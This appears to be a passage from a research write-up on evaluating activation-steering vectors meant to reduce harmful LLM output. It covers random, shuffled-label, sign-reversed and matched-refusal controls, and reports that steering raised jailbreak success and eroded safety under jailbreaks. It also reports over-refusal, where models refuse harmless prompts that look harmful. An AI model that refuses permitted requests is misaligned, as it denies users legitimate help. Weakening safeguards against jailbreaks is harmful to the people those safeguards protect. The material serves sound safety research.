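Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector points mostly where they vary little, so later layers may respond weakly to it. A random SAE feature is a harder control because the autoencoder uses its direction to represent real activations. In a comparison on one harmful request, Korznikov and colleagues found that random SAE features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random directions of the same strength. In Khindkar and Povarova's Gemma experiment, by contrast, random groups of features never induced a refusal.

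If steering with a feature labelled "malice" lowers harmful output and steering with randomly drawn features doesn't, the effect depends on the choice of feature. That feature could still promote refusal, whatever its label.

The random features should resemble the tested one, but it isn't obvious in what respect. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama 3.1 8B. Duan measured how consistently each feature changed the model's predictions across texts and how many later features it disturbed. Properties such as how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction predicted these side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature is active. The best predictor differed between models, and the tests did not involve safety. Still, a researcher who matches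 random features only on frequency and strength may get controls that disturb the model much more or much less than the tested feature does.

For a vector built by contrasting two groups of prompts, the researcher can shuffle the labels. She randomly relabels the same prompts "harmful" or "harmless", takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and scales it to the original vector's length. Shuffling makes the groups nearly alike, so the difference would otherwise be too short for a fair comparison. If the shuffled vector works as well as the original, the original's effect doesn't depend on the labels. If it fails, the labels matter, but this control can't show which differences between harmful and harmless prompts produce the effect.

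Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, used both random and shuffled-label vectors as controls in a study of models that answer questions about images. They wanted to make the models decline questions that the image can't settle, so the experiment is about refusal but not harm. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it had declined by itself, subtracted the average for those it had answered, and added the result during generation. This steering vector raised refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of three models and seven prompt wordings.

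The researchers tested the controls on two of the seven wordings, with one random and one shuffled vector per model. They shuffled labels only within each category of question, which kept the mix of subjects the same. The real vector raised refusal by 3.9 to 9.7 points compared with no steering, and by 4.9 to 11.9 points compared with the controls. The second range is higher because the controls lowered refusal in nearly every comparison, by up to 3.6 points, which is another sign that steering with a meaningless vector can weaken refusal.

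Suresh and colleagues also checked for blanket refusal by asking the models to describe each test image in four ways. No model refused any of its 704 requests, with or without steering. They caution that one random seed and two wordings don't show how random vectors behave in general, and that the description requests don't show that the models would still answer every question that can be answered from an image. The vector's effect also doesn't prove that an unsteered model uses this direction to decide whether it has enough evidence.

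### Reversing the sign

Subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it gives a control with the same length, the same layer and the same axis. Broken text should appear at either sign, while a real shift along the axis should reverse. If H(m) is the harmfulness score at multiplier m, the change has two parts:

directional part = [H(m) − H(−m)] / 2

shared part = [H(m) + H(−m)] / 2 − H(0)

The directional and shared parts add up to the total change, H(m) − H(0). Suppose the unsteered score is 0.40, and steering gives 0.08 at m = 1 and 0.52 at m = −1. At m = 1, the directional part is −0.22 and the shared part is −0.10, so about a third of the fall doesn't depend on the sign of m. In Li and Kasneci's study, the automated jailbreak's success rose by 14.3 points at +1 and 12.7 at −1. The directional part at +1 is therefore 0.8 points and the shared part is 13.5, so almost none of the loss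 of safety depended on which way the vectors pointed.

A shared part can also appear when scores are already near their limit. If the unsteered model answers almost every harmful request, the reversed vector can raise that rate only slightly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which swept its vectors through both signs, somewhat eases this concern for moderate strengths. It found that a straight line described most effects fairly well within the range that kept text intact. A statistical test rejected the straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was small.

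Reversing the sign of a steering vector is a good way to expose generic damage. But it doesn't help distinguish a specific mechanism from a general shift toward refusal, because vectors for refusal, harmfulness and malice should all have opposite effects when reversed.

### A refusal vector matched on harm

Since the rival explanation is that steering merely adds refusal, the best comparison is with a vector that does exactly that. Call the vector under test v and a plain refusal vector r. The researcher adds r at the same layer and tokens and adjusts its strength until it lowers harm by the same amount:

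choose α so that H(αr) = H(v)

Then she compares everything else, above all how often the two steered models refuse harmless requests.

Suppose v and the refusal vector r both cut H from 0.40 to 0.20, and r raises refusals of borderline harmless prompts from 10% to 35%. If v also raises them to 35%, extra refusal could explain the whole result. If v raises them to only 12%, the kind of refusal r induces is a poor explanation for the drop in H. If v raises them to 60%, r is the better choice because it achieves the same drop in H with fewer refusals of harmless prompts.

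Matching vectors by how much they reduce harmful output matters because two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in their effect. A weaker vector nearly always has fewer side effects, so without matching, v might look precise only because it does less. The random and shuffled controls don't need this matching because the question is whether they have any effect at all.

It is safer to match the two vectors at several intermediate levels of harmful output and compare the curves, because if both reduce it to zero, one may be far stronger than necessary. Any gate should apply to both vectors, or the researcher may credit v with the gate's selectivity. The choice of r also matters, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with a refusal vector built from refusing and complying replies to the same prompts.

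Even if a vector clearly outperforms r, it could still work by making the model refuse. For example, it could sharpen the model's judgement of harm and so cause fewer refusals of borderline prompts than r does. Distinguishing a change in judgement from a change in refusal requires a test of judgement, such as the reply inversion task.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) left refusal-inducing vectors out of their *SteeringSafety* benchmark for two reasons. They said that adding the refusal vector makes a model refuse everything, and their models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the test prompts before steering, which left almost no harm to remove. Both reasons are sensible in a survey of side effects. But a claim that steering removes harm in some special way needs evidence that it does better than indiscriminate refusal, on prompts that the unsteered model often answers harmfully.

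### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Everyday requests are too easy for this comparison. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's apparent harmfulness, s, plus the amount steering adds exceeds zero. A request for a soup recipe might have s = −5, a question about killing a computer process −1, and a harmful request that the model wrongly answers −0.5. If steering adds 1.5, the model refuses the harmful request and the computer question but still gives the recipe. Testing only recipes would therefore show no over-refusal. Phi-3 Mini behaved this way under O'Brien and colleagues' stronger clamp, refusing most of Wild Guard's safe prompts but no benchmark questions. The image descriptions in Suresh and colleagues' study are more like the recipe request than the computer question.

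*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke". Others ask about violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, most of them small edits of the safe ones, and help identify models that answer everything.

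Comparing refusals across the ten types can show what a model is reacting to. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in a safe context such as a game, but only 3 of the 25 about public facts like a queen's date of birth. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were overreacting to particular words. These rates are dated, but the breakdown is still useful for testing a steering vector. If the vector's extra refusals follow alarming words across all ten types, it is probably not improving the model's judgment of harm.

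The labelling scheme has a category for partial refusal, where a model first declines and then answers. Partial refusals made up another 21.6% of Llama 2's replies, and a judge with only two labels would have had to assign each of them to one class or the other. Full compliance covers any direct attempt at an answer, even an inaccurate or irrelevant one, so evaluating steered models still requires the separate label for invalid answers.

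Small test sets also miss small effects. If a model refuses 10% of 250 prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 percentage points on either side. With 1,000 prompts, that shrinks to 1.9. *OR-Bench* (2024) provides 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including a hard subset of 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts for contrast. PHTest has 3,260 such "pseudo-harmful" prompts, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of false refusals. Running the same prompts with and without steering also makes the comparison more precise.

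### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, put such prompts to work in a fuller set of tests. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps a closely related behaviour that steering was supposed to leave alone.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps that related behaviour on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

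All three concern the model's behavior, so they are forms of input selectivity in the sense used here, and none identifies the mechanism.

Their experiment steers in the opposite direction from most of those above. They tried to make models answer harmless prompts that the models wrongly refuse, while preserving refusal of harmful ones. They tested five methods. The first takes a difference in means, the second uses the weights of a linear classifier, and the next two, a supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1, learn the vector by training. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, builds a direction for false refusal, makes it perpendicular to a direction for true refusal, and removes it from the activations. In the main results, the training data for the first four methods also included examples of refused harmful requests, to help preserve those refusals.

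Each cell below gives the unsteered rate in per cent, then the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. PHTest and OR-Bench-hard measure how often the model complied with harmless prompts. The last two columns show how often Llama Guard 2 classified replies to harmful requests as safe.

| Model | PHTest | OR-Bench-hard | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with jailbreaks |
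|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84; +4 to +10 | 43; −21 to +57 | 97; −10 to +1 | 55; −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84; +4 to +10 | 52; −2 to +38 | 88; −3 to +5 | 60; −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68; +16 to +32 | 64; +2 to +31 | 95; −8 to +1 | 92; −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63; +9 to +18 | 35; +15 to +20 | 92; +4 | 60; −16 to −10 |

Most methods changed safety very little on plain harmful requests, but every method reduced it in every model when jailbreaks were added. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55% of the starting rate, which corresponds to the drop of 19 to 30 points in the table. A test on plain requests alone would have missed nearly all of the loss.

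Partial orthogonalization also reduced robustness, by 9 to 25 points, even though its direction is perpendicular to the one for true refusal. This agrees with the projection test on trait vectors, where removing the refusal component left most of the change in harm intact. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests resemble harmless ones internally, so a vector for answering harmless requests also affects harmful ones. Their evidence is a plot of the two main axes of variation at one layer, where groups that are separate in other dimensions can overlap.

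One result shows why the tests should include general specificity. On Qwen2.5 7B, the supervised steering vector cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and made the text far less fluent. It also had the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks, 5 points, and raised safety on plain harmful requests by 5 points. It damaged the model most of the five methods but ranked best on safety alone, and the damage may well partly explain that ranking.

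When steering is meant to reduce harm, the target and the protected behaviour swap. The target becomes fewer harmful answers, and the protected behaviour becomes helpfulness on harmless prompts that look harmful. The definition of general specificity stays the same, but control specificity becomes the change in refusals on XSTest, OR-Bench or PHTest.

Robust specificity is easier to test incorrectly. Testing new jailbreaks is worthwhile, but it measures whether steering still reduces harm. To check whether steering still spares harmless users, the model needs to be given harmless requests in unfamiliar forms, such as an XSTest question inside the same elaborate role-play that a jailbreak would use. If the vector or gate has learned to react to the role-play, the model will refuse the question. The matched refusal vector should go through all of these tests as well, since a five-point loss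 means little without knowing the loss from plain refusal.

### Effects on behaviour that nobody targeted

Refusals and exam questions cover only a small part of what steering can change. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the results on 18 datasets, grouped into nine areas of safety. They steered to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. For the areas they had not targeted, they summarised the changes as

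entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

where n is the number of untargeted datasets. The formula counts improvements and losses alike and can dilute a serious failure. If one score out of 16 falls by 0.50 and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only 0.125, so the individual scores need reading too.

Steering affected reasoning least, with entanglement below 2% in every case, and social behaviours such as sycophancy most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another. One kind of hallucination steering also left Llama 3.1 8B partly jailbroken and less moral in its judgements, even when a gate controlled when to apply it. Steering papers most often check for side effects with a reasoning test, but a stable score on that test is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

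The forecasting study measured a wider range of behaviours. It steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and used a judge to score every reply on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs it tested showed a side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by about 0.007, but that control was small and used one random seed.

A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. A vector that happens to make answers shorter and vaguer will lower a StrongREJECT harm score without changing refusal, malice or knowledge. Comparing the level of detail in answers to harmless questions would reveal this effect.

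*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* also casts doubt on the popular shortcut of using a vector's cosine with the refusal direction to predict its effect on refusal. On a subset of 26 vectors in Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect was 0.01, 0.24 or 0.05, depending on the set-up. Li and colleagues had found that the cosine was strongly related to jailbreak success in most of their models. They used fewer traits, a different outcome and prompts designed to break refusal, any of which could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, researchers still need to count refusals even when a vector's cosine is low.

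### Predictions for the five explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is at work. The random direction has the same length as the steering vector, and the refusal vector in the fourth column produces the same fall in harm. Real vectors may combine effects from several rows, so researchers need to classify the replies before comparing them with these predictions.

| Explanation | Random direction | Sign reversed | Harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with a matched refusal vector | Refusal disabled | Reply inversion task |
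|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More refusal | Much smaller fall in harm | Fewer refusals, more harm | About as many refusals | Fall disappears | Shift towards "No", whatever the request |
| Changed judgement of harm | Much smaller fall | Requests seem milder, more harm | Extra refusals, concentrated on prompts close to the targeted harm | Fall disappears | Shift towards "Certainly" |
| Suppressed trait | Much smaller fall | Trait and harm both increase | Few extra refusals, normal answers | Fall remains, with fluent and harmless answers | Little change |
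| Lost ability | Much smaller fall | Harm may not increase | Few extra refusals, weak answers on nearby subjects | Fall remains, with failed attempts to comply | Little change |
| Broken or evasive text | Similar fall if any strong push breaks the text | Similar fall | Few clear refusals, many invalid answers | Fall remains, with gibberish or evasion | Often neither word |
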